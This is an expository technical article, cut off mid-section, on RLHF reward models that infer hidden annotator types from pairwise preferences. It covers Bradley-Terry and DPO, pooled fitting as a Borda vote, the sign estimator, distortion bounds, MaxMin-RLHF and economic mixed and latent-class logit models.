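# Reward models that infer hidden annotator types from preference comparisons

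## Learning rewards from the choices of people who disagree

A reward model is a function, learned from human choices, that scores an answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these scores to train language models toward answers that people like. They usually fit a single reward model to everyone's pooled choices, which assumes that all the annotators, the people who make the choices, want the same thing. But annotators often want different things. Over hundreds of comparisons, one may consistently prefer thorough answers and another short ones. One line of research therefore treats each annotator's taste as a hidden variable and infers it from their choices, without a questionnaire about age, politics or values.

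RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes it from instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. RLHF mostly shapes style, tone and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Annotators can disagree about these qualities without any of them being wrong.

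### Collecting comparisons

An annotator sees a prompt or a whole conversation and picks the better of two answers from a model. Comparisons became the standard format largely because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The chosen answer may still be incorrect, because the annotator only judges whether it is better than the other.

Many interfaces also have annotators rate how strong their preference is. Lambert recounts that in Anthropic's early work, annotators used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for ties. Anthropic then reduced the ratings to a binary choice for training, and most developers do the same. Meta included preference strength in the loss for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

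Annotators often work for outside vendors, and the buyer and vendor agree on long instructions about what counts as better. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow such instructions or their own values, so disagreement in the data may reflect different tastes or different readings of the instructions. When several people judge the same pair, their votes often split. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that standard practice keeps only the majority label. Some datasets are also anonymous, meaning that they don't record which annotator made each choice.

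### From choices to a reward

The link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 whose classic use is ranking players from the results of their matches. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

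If the two rewards are equal, the choice is a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. (The Plackett-Luce model extends the rule to rankings of three or more answers.) To fit the reward, developers look for the function that makes the recorded choices most probable. With $y^w_n$ for the winner and $y^l_n$ for the loser of comparison $n$, they minimise the negative log-likelihood

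$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_n \log \sigma\big(r(x_n, y^w_n) - r(x_n, y^l_n)\big).$$

In practice $r$ is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public leaderboard where 130 chatbots were compared more than 1.7 million times, with an average of over 26,000 comparisons for each chatbot. An answer in a preference dataset is typically compared with only one other answer, once. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer, so a network is needed to apply what it learns from one text to similar ones.

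Sun and colleagues also spell out the formula's assumptions about annotators. Each answer has a true reward. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's reward and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, independently for every comparison. (The same formula results if annotators share one set of scores and choose with some randomness.) The Bradley-Terry model therefore allows people to disagree, but because the biases are independent, an annotator who picked the short answer on one prompt is no more likely than anyone else to pick the short answer on the next. Work on hidden types starts by dropping this independence assumption.

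### From a reward to a policy

A policy, in this literature, is a language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers. RLHF starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after instruction tuning, and searches for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

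The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. Developers want the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will drift to answers that score well without being good.

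The training itself is expensive and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut of the same name, DPO, which starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

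The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_n \log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^w_n\mid x_n)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_n\mid x_n)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^l_n\mid x_n)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_n\mid x_n)}\right).$$

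Developers can minimise the DPO loss directly on stored comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. But DPO still assumes a single shared reward, which the policy represents implicitly, so pooling the choices of people who disagree affects DPO just as it affects ordinary RLHF.

### What the choices leave undetermined

A model is identifiable when no two different settings of its parameters predict the same data. Bradley-Terry rewards are not quite identifiable, because adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged, and so every choice probability too. Since annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, the data leave one constant undetermined for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* includes a proof that this constant does not change the best policy either, because it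 multiplies every weight $e^{r/\beta}$ for that prompt by the same factor, which the normalisation removes. For a fixed set of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) states in its discussion of identifiability that chains of wins must also connect every pair of items in both directions. Otherwise, the data cannot place one group of items relative to another.

The scale of the reward is a harder problem. Suppose the formula includes a temperature $\tau$ for the noisiness of choices, so that the probability becomes $\sigma\big((r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\tau\big)$. Doubling both the rewards and $\tau$ leaves this probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot determine the scale. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers how much weight a user puts on each of several quality scores, and removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to one. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model removes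 it by fixing the noise at a standard size. Its rewards are therefore measured in units of noise. A gap of 2 describes how reliably people pick the better answer, which may not reflect how much they care about the difference.

Comparisons reveal the size of a reward gap only because people choose inconsistently. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards. If annotators always chose the answer with the higher reward, gaps of 0.1 and 10 would produce identical data.

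Even this much depends on the formula being right. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators whose attention to a pair varies and who lean by default toward one of the answers. Under this model, any reward function can reproduce the observed choice rates exactly, given some pattern of default leanings, so more data of the same kind does not help identify the right one.

### Two tastes in one dataset

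Suppose that prompts come with a detailed answer and a short one. Of the annotators, 70% are type A and give the detailed answer 2 more units of reward than the short one. The other 30% are type B and give it 2 fewer. Under the Bradley-Terry model a type A annotator picks the detailed answer 88% of the time and a type B annotator 12% of the time. In the pooled data the detailed answer wins at a rate of

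$$0.7 \times 0.881 + 0.3 \times 0.119 \approx 0.652.$$

A single reward model fits this rate with a gap of $\log(0.652/0.348) \approx 0.63$. Nobody in the population has that gap, and it is smaller than the average gap of $0.7\times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$. Fang and colleagues explain that a Bradley-Terry reward can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two answers, so a population split between firm opposites looks the same as one in which everybody leans slightly toward detail. Those two populations produce the same anonymous data on this pair, although their average reward gaps differ (0.8 and 0.63). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes more generally that anonymous preferences are not enough to learn the average reward.

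The single reward model reproduces the 65% exactly, so it has no error by the usual measure of fit. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a starker example of the same problem. One of two equal-sized groups chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a model that swaps these rates still matches the overall 50% exactly.

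Ignoring annotator types makes predictions of individual choices less accurate. Always predicting the detailed answer is right 65% of the time, while predicting from each annotator's type is right 88% of the time. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that when choices come from a mixture of types, the prediction loss of any single Bradley-Terry reward stays above a lower bound, however flexible the reward function. This bound rises as the types' choice probabilities move apart.

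Training a policy then magnifies the compromise. If the reference policy produces the two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.63 makes the detailed answer about 540 times as likely as the short one. Nearly everyone gets the detailed answer, including the 30% who would reject it seven times out of eight.

### Putting types into the likelihood

The remedy that stays closest to the standard method is a mixture model. Suppose there are $K$ annotator types. Type $k$ has its own reward function $r_k$ and a mixing weight $\eta_k$, its share of the population. Annotator $i$ makes $m_i$ comparisons. If the data record who made each choice, the likelihood is

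$$L = \prod_{i}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},y^w_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij},y^l_{ij})\big).$$

The inner product is the probability of all of annotator $i$'s choices, supposing that $i$ belongs to type $k$. The sum averages that probability over the types, because the annotator's type is unknown, and the outer product runs over annotators. The inner product sits inside the sum because each annotator keeps the same type across all comparisons. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, build a version of DPO on this structure. They assume that annotators receive prompts at random, so a prompt alone gives no information about the type.

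With anonymous data there is no annotator to take the product over, and the sum applies to each comparison separately:

$$L_{\text{anon}} = \prod_{n}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\, \sigma\big(r_k(x_n,y^w_n) - r_k(x_n,y^l_n)\big).$$

Shen and colleagues use this form in MiCRo, except that their mixing weights vary with the prompt and each comparison, rather than each person, has its own $k$. The two likelihoods are the same if each annotator makes only one comparison and the weights are constant.

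The two likelihoods give different predictions once the same person makes a second comparison. Suppose someone from the example sees two prompts, each with a detailed and a short answer. Both types are consistent, so the chance that the person picks detail once and brevity once is only 21%. If two random people each judge one of the prompts, the chance of such a split is 45%. A single reward model with its gap of 0.63 predicts 45% in both cases. The first likelihood can account for this difference, but the second has no term for it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a related result for annotators who judge the same pair twice. The disagreement rate between different people, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, measures exactly how much of the disagreement is lasting. Anonymous binary choices determine only the average preference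 on a pair, not whether the disagreement is noise or a stable split.

Researchers differ on how to model such disagreement. Some keep a single reward and change how they fit it. *The Sign Estimator*, for instance, changes the standard fit because it can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Others fit discrete annotator types, as in the mixture above. Others instead give each annotator a latent vector, a list of continuous numbers inferred from that person's choices. Spatial models place people and answers in one shared space, where each person has an ideal point and likes an answer less the farther it lies from that point. Some researchers doubt that the person is the right unit to model, since the same annotator may judge one pair by helpfulness and the next by brevity. They treat the labelling criterion behind each comparison as the hidden variable.

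## The case for keeping one reward model

Modelling annotator types takes more parameters, more data and often a record of who made each choice. Developers who plan to serve everyone with one policy may not need the types. That depends on what a single reward model learns from the pooled comparisons of people who disagree, and on whether a better training method could get it to learn what the developers want.

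### Pooled fitting as a vote

A single reward fitted to a mixed population ranks answers the way a voting rule would. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the rule as the Borda count. Suppose that a prompt has $m$ possible answers, that the dataset compares every pair equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer its own score. Write $p(a \succ b)$ for the rate at which $a$ beats $b$ across the whole population, counting an answer against itself as one half. The Borda count of $a$ is its average win rate:

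$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_b p(a \succ b).$$

At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a \succ b) = m\,\mathrm{BC}(a).$$

The left side rises with $r(a)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count always gets a higher reward.

The Borda winner may not have the highest average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which three equally common types of annotator judge summaries. The first type values the long summary at 4, the medium at 1 and the short at 0. The second values the short at 4, the medium at 1 and the long at 0. The third values the medium at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries both average 1.33, and the medium averages 1. But the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so the pooled reward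 ranks it first.

Unlike averages, Borda counts limit how much any one person's strong feelings can matter. If people always pick the answer they value more, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from mostly high-income customers. These customers would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the few students who need the grant, but they can only put it at the top of their own rankings, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The same limit can also be a protection, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

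The ranking also depends on which answers are compared, because each win rate is an average over the opponents in the dataset. In another example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, raising a third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. The same paper estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 20% of the questions, some change in how often each option appeared would alter the Borda ranking.

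Pooled fitting can still rank answers correctly by average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does so when people's deviations from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer, plus a mild condition on that distribution's shape. Tastes such as a liking for brevity break the independence condition because they raise or lower the reward of many answers together. Even then, the loss of accuracy can be modest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* simulated three equally common annotator types who liked long, short and mid-length text. An ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%.

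### Why firm preferences count for less

*The Sign Estimator* describes the same bias in terms of rewards instead of rankings. Suppose that a language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of features, and that a person's reward is the dot product of those features with a taste vector $w$. Let $X$ be the difference between the features of two answers, so that the person picks the first with probability $\sigma(X^\top w)$. With unlimited data, the pooled vector $\hat w$ satisfies

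$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X^\top \hat w)\,X\big] = \mathbb{E}_w\,\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X^\top w)\,X\big].$$

If $X$ follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, an identity called Stein's lemma replaces each factor $X$ by a derivative. The result is

$$\hat w \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[v(w)\,w\big], \qquad v(w) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X^\top w)\,(1-\sigma(X^\top w))\big].$$

The pooled vector is therefore a weighted average of people's tastes, where the weight $v(w)$ is the variance of a person's choices. This variance is 0.25 for someone equally likely to choose either side of a pair, and about 0.01 for someone who picks one side 99% of the time.

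For example, if two groups of equal size have taste vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, the average is $(1,0)$. The second group's vector is shorter, so its choices are noisier and it gets a weight of about 0.21, compared with 0.14 for the first group. The pooled vector therefore points about 13° away from the average, toward the second group, even though that group's preferences are weaker.

*The Sign Estimator* goes further and claims that standard fitting ignores people with the firmest preferences, because $v(w)\,w$ shrinks to zero as $w$ grows. This claim is too strong for Gaussian features. When $X^\top w$ has a large standard deviation $s$, the weight $v(w)$ falls roughly as $0.4/s$ while $w$ grows in proportion to $s$, so their product levels off at a constant. People with very firm preferences therefore keep their influence, but even firmer preferences would add almost nothing to it.

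### Estimating the average directly

The strongest case for one reward model starts from the goal of maximising the average reward in the population. This goal has a long history in economics, where John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that a few axioms about social choice lead to a sum of individual utilities. A developer with this goal needs only the average taste, which is one vector, however many types there are. The vector's direction is mainly what matters, not its length, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty $\beta$.

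The sign estimator is a way to find that direction from anonymous data. It rests on an assumption of symmetry. For any two answers, let $\Delta$ be the average reward gap in the population and $\Delta + e$ the gap for a particular person. Symmetry means that deviations $e$ and $-e$ are equally common. The population's win rate for the first answer is then

$$g(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\sigma(\Delta + e)\big].$$

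This function rises with $\Delta$. It equals one half at $\Delta = 0$ because $\sigma(e)$ and $\sigma(-e)$ add up to 1 and the two deviations are equally common. So the first answer wins more than half of its comparisons exactly when its average reward is higher. How much people disagree affects the size of the majority, but not which answer wins it.

Standard fitting tries to match the size. The sign estimator uses only the side, by replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with a classification loss:

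$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sign}}(r) = -\sum_n \operatorname{sign}\big(r(x_n,y^w_n)-r(x_n,y^l_n)\big).$$

Minimising this loss means finding the reward that ranks the winner above the loser in as many comparisons as possible. *The Sign Estimator* proves that, under symmetry, any reward that minimises this loss with unlimited data orders answers by their average reward. If rewards are linear and the feature differences are spread continuously around zero, the only solution is the direction of the average taste vector. In the example with the vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, the sign estimator would recover $(1,0)$ without the 13° error.

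The estimator learns more slowly in exchange for this robustness. With $n$ comparisons, its angular error shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. A candidate direction at a small angle $\alpha$ from the true one orders only a fraction of the pairs differently, roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, and these are mostly close calls. Choosing it therefore raises the expected loss by only about $\alpha^2$, while chance variation in the difference between the two directions' losses is about $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. The directions become distinguishable once $\alpha^2$ exceeds $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$, which happens when $\alpha$ exceeds about $n^{-1/3}$. Halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary logistic regression whose assumptions hold. But methods that estimate the whole distribution of tastes without assuming its shape have rates like $n^{-1/d}$ for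 $d$ features, which is far too slow to be useful when $d$ is in the thousands.

The classification loss is also hard to minimise, because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a pair changes order. The researchers therefore replace $\operatorname{sign}(t)$ with the smooth function $2\sigma(\lambda t) - 1$ and raise $\lambda$ from 1 to 15 during training. The usual approach of substituting a convex loss would not help, since the most natural choice is the logistic loss used in standard fitting.

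### A test on simulated people

*The Sign Estimator* tests the method on 200 "digital twins", simulated people based on real Americans who had each answered about 500 survey questions. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each person's answers and recorded the probability that, in that role, it would prefer one response to another, using 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. From these probabilities they fitted a taste vector with 2,880 entries for each twin, and treated the mean of the 200 vectors as the truth. They then drew simulated users from the twins, generated choices from their vectors, and tried to recover the mean from those choices alone.

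With 200,000 comparisons, standard fitting produced a reward direction 63° from the true average, while the sign estimator's was 41° away. Two random directions in so many dimensions are almost exactly 90° apart. The reward from standard fitting disagreed with the true average on about 12% of pairs, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator. Raising the variance of the personas' tastes twelvefold made both methods worse and widened the gap between them, with disagreement rising to 18% for standard fitting and 11% for the sign estimator. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the sign estimator tolerates at least some departure from it.

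The study also tested a rival method that tracks individual users, sorts them into $K$ groups, fits a reward to each group and averages the results. With two groups this method beat standard fitting, but it got worse with three and five, and the sign estimator beat it every time. The researchers suggest that splitting the users left too little data per group, or that the algorithm settled on poor groupings. In the set-up they describe, 4,000 users judge five pairs each, and it is hard to infer anyone's type from five choices.

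This is good evidence that developers who want only an average don't need a mixture. It is weaker evidence about human disagreement, because one language model was used to simulate every persona, and two personas' probabilities for the same pair differed by only 10 percentage points on average. A 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method predicted preferences better than standard fitting and several methods that model user groups.

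### Unequal groups

*The Sign Estimator* motivates the method with a simpler population, and there the method fails. Some 70% of people mildly favour an option and gain 1 unit of reward from it, while the other 30% strongly oppose it and lose $M$ units. The average is $0.7 - 0.3M$, which is negative once $M$ exceeds 2.33. The option's win rate is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-M),$$

which is 52.6% when $M = 3$ and never falls below 51.2%, however large $M$ becomes. Standard fitting gives the option a positive reward and so recommends it, at a potentially unlimited cost to the 30%. *The Sign Estimator* presents this as a failure of standard fitting. But a win rate above one half also leads the sign estimator to recommend the option.

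Symmetry does not hold here. Measured from the average, 70% of people sit $0.3(1+M)$ above it and 30% sit $0.7(1+M)$ below. With two types who disagree, the deviations can be symmetric only if the groups are the same size. A bell-shaped spread of tastes also satisfies the assumption, but a majority facing a smaller, more intense minority does not. The sign estimator can still be right about an asymmetric population. In the earlier example of detailed and short answers, the 70% and the 30% felt equally strongly, so the majority and the average agreed. The estimator goes wrong when the minority feels strongly enough to outweigh the majority's numbers in the average.

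No other way of analysing the same data would solve this. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm by "distortion", the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward that a method achieves in the worst case. They put each person's rewards between 0 and 1 and let people choose $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(r(a)-r(b)))$, where $\kappa$ sets how sharply choices respond to rewards. They then construct a population in which a small minority gives one special answer a reward of 1 and all others 0. Everyone else gives the special answer 0 and all others a tiny reward $\epsilon$. If the minority has share $q$, the special answer wins exactly half of its comparisons when

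$$q\big(\sigma(\kappa) - \tfrac12\big) = (1-q)\big(\tfrac12 - \sigma(-\kappa\epsilon)\big) \approx (1-q)\,\frac{\kappa\epsilon}{4}.$$

The special answer's average reward is $q$ and every other answer's is $(1-q)\epsilon$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{q}{(1-q)\,\epsilon} \approx \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

or about 2.5 when $\kappa = 5$ and 5 when $\kappa = 10$. Yet every comparison in the data is a coin flip, so nothing distinguishes the special answer from the rest. With many answers to choose from, any method will almost certainly pick a worse one, even with infinite data.

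This proof assumes that each person makes one comparison. If people make several, each person's choices are correlated. Gölz and colleagues note that an elaborate method might use these correlations to find the special answer. Standard fitting ignores the correlations, and its guarantee does not improve. The average is easiest to estimate without types when the population is symmetric. When the population is asymmetric, a developer may need to know who made which choices even to find the average.

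Gölz and colleagues also show that, without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the distortion of standard fitting is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 when $\kappa = 5$. If the policy must stay close to the reference, distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. In their example, most comparisons involve an answer that the reference policy almost never gives. The fitted reward mostly reflects that answer and misorders the two answers that the policy must choose between. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential growth to this mismatch between the answers compared and the answers the reference policy gives. If the compared answers come from the reference policy, standard RLHF with limits on the size of the reward has a distortion proportional to $\kappa$, which is the best possible up to a constant. So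 a developer who keeps one reward can avoid the worst outcomes by collecting comparisons between answers that the model would give.

### An impossibility theorem about minorities

All of these results judge a reward by the population average. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look instead at how far one reward falls short for each group. They assume linear rewards, feature vectors no longer than $D$, unlimited data and a single group $u$ whose choices stand out most. Their Lemma 1 says that the pooled vector misses this group's own vector $w_u$ by at least

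$$\|\hat w - w_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, and $\epsilon$ now measures how distinctive its choices are. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The bound is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups.

Theorem 1 carries the error over to the policy. It compares the score that group $u$ would give its own ideal policy with the score it gives the policy trained on the pooled reward, where each score is the group's average reward minus the KL penalty. The difference is at least

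$$\frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\;\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u),$$

where $\lambda$ measures how varied the features are and $L$ is one divided by the smallest probability that a policy gives to any answer. The last step of the proof squares the bound from Lemma 1, so the factor should be $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$, which is smaller. The bound is also tiny for a language model, which gives most possible texts a probability very close to zero and so makes $L$ enormous.

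A more basic problem is that the proof assumes the pooled reward reproduces the population's choice rates exactly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot match every mixture of Bradley-Terry models. In a version of the earlier example with three lengths, the 70% give long, medium and short answers rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the 30% give them 0, 2 and 4. Long beats medium 65% of the time, and medium beats short at the same rate, so the fitted gap for each pair is 0.63, as before. A single Bradley-Terry model that matches both rates must put the long answer 1.26 above the short one and predict that it wins 78% of the time, but it actually wins 69% of the time.

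So Lemma 1 is unproven as stated. A weaker version holds without the flawed step. A single reward vector cannot equal two different vectors, so it must misrepresent at least one group. The flawed step was meant to show that a group's error has a minimum that rises as the group's share falls. The Gaussian formula gives this idea some support, since each group pulls the pooled vector in proportion to its size, but the pull also depends on how firmly the group chooses.

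Even a sound version of the theorem would not settle whether to fit types. The theorem compares a shared policy with one tailored to a single group, and any shared policy will fall short of some group's ideal if the groups' ideals differ. This also applies to the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, which clusters annotators into types and then trains one shared policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off type.

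Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than their proof. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators, one that preferred answers an elementary school student could easily understand and one that preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. They trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' preferences, in ratios from 1:1 to 10:1, and tested how often it predicted each group's choices. The last column of the table shows the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

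| Ratio | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Simple average | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

At a 1:1 ratio, the model predicted both groups' preferences fairly well, probably because they agreed on many pairs. At 2:1 its accuracy on the minority was slightly below 50%, and at 10:1 it was 42%. Accuracy on the majority rose by only about 5 points. Yet the weighted accuracy was almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer who checked only the accuracy on data like the training set would miss the problem.

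A minority can lose out even when nobody's wishes conflict. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated annotators cared only that a review was positive, and the other 20% cared only that it was short. A short, positive review would have pleased everyone. But the language model GPT-2, trained on the pooled reward, wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

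## Taste as a distribution: latent class and mixed logit models in economics

Economists have long estimated people's tastes from the cars, routes and brands they choose. Many treat taste as a distribution over the population and use these choices to estimate its shape. The average taste is only one summary of that distribution, which may also include minorities with unusual or strong preferences.

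### Why plain logit fails

The simplest model in this field is multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to a choice among several options. Suppose that option $j$ has the feature vector $x_j$ and that everyone has the same taste vector $w$. The probability of choosing option $i$ is then

$$L_i(w) = \frac{e^{w\cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{w\cdot x_j}}.$$

The ratio of any two of these probabilities depends only on the two options concerned. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

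Multinomial logit can make absurd predictions. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a classic example. A commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the other half. The city adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. The new bus should take passengers mainly from the blue bus. But multinomial logit must keep the car and the blue bus equally likely, and it gives the red bus the same probability as the blue one. The predicted car share therefore falls from one half to one third.

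A mixture of tastes mostly fixes the problem. Suppose that half of all commuters give the car 3 more units of reward than a bus, and the other half give it 3 fewer. The car's share is again one half before the red bus arrives. Afterward, the first group drives 91% of the time instead of 95%, and the second 2% instead of 5%, so the overall car share falls only to 47%. The population as a whole violates the independence property even though each group still obeys it.

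### The mixed logit model

A mixed logit model averages the logit formula over a distribution of tastes with density $f$:

$$P_i = \int L_i(w)\, f(w\mid\theta)\, dw.$$

Researchers usually choose a family for $f$, such as the normal distribution, and estimate its parameters $\theta$, such as the mean and covariance. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, credit the model to two 1980 studies, one by Boyd and Mellman and the other by Cardell and Dunbar. Both modelled demand for cars from market shares, so they had to compute the integral only once for the whole market rather than once per buyer.

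When a person makes $T$ choices $y = (y_1,\dots,y_T)$, the product over choices goes inside the integral, just as it went inside the sum over annotator types:

$$P(y\mid\theta) = \int \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} L_{y_t}(w)\Big] f(w\mid\theta)\, dw.$$

Mixed logit owes much of its standing to a theorem by McFadden and Train about random-utility models. In these models, each person picks the option with the highest utility to them, which depends partly on factors the researcher cannot observe. They proved that a mixed logit model can match the choice probabilities of any such model as closely as desired, under a few conditions. The observed features of options and traits of people must lie within closed and bounded sets. The options in a choice set must be distinct, and their number must have an upper limit. Utility must be bounded and vary continuously with everything that affects it, and the distribution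 of the unobserved factors must vary continuously with the observed ones. Ties must have zero probability.

The proof replaces the true utility with a polynomial whose coefficients vary from person to person. It then adds a little of the random noise that produces the logit formula. Because ties have zero probability, small enough noise rarely changes anyone's choice.

The theorem therefore relies on the researcher's freedom to build new features from the original ones. Many applied studies use only the original features. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows that, for a fixed set of $J$ options with $K$ features each, models with random taste vectors can then approximate every random-utility model only if the feature vectors are affinely independent. This means that no option's features are a weighted combination of the others' with weights that sum to one, which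 normally requires $K \ge J-1$.

Suppose length is the only feature, and a medium answer is exactly halfway in length between a short one and a long one. Each person's reward for the medium answer is then the average of their rewards for the other two, plus a constant that is the same for everybody. A linear mixed logit model can therefore include people who firmly rank the medium answer first or people who firmly rank it last, but not both. Adding squared length as a second feature removes this restriction. In a dataset of DVD sales with four products and two features, *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* finds that linear mixed logit cannot closely approximate half of the 24 possible rankings.

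Even with enough features, the theorem proves only that a suitable distribution of tastes exists. It doesn't show how to find one, and McFadden and Train warn that the data may not identify it. Scheid and colleagues explain that choice rates from a finite number of choice sets impose finitely many restrictions, while an unrestricted distribution has infinitely many unknowns. Several distributions may therefore fit the data equally well but predict different choices when the options change.

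### Latent classes

If taste can take only $K$ values, the integral becomes a sum:

$$P_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, L_i(w_k).$$

The mixture model for annotator types has the same structure as what economists call a latent class logit model, with two options in each choice. *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure* (Kamakura and Russell, 1989) is an early example that divides a market into segments that differ in brand preference and price sensitivity.

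Class membership can also depend on observed traits. If $z$ lists a person's traits, the mixing weights become

$$\eta_k(z) = \frac{e^{\lambda_k\cdot z}}{\sum_{l} e^{\lambda_l\cdot z}},$$

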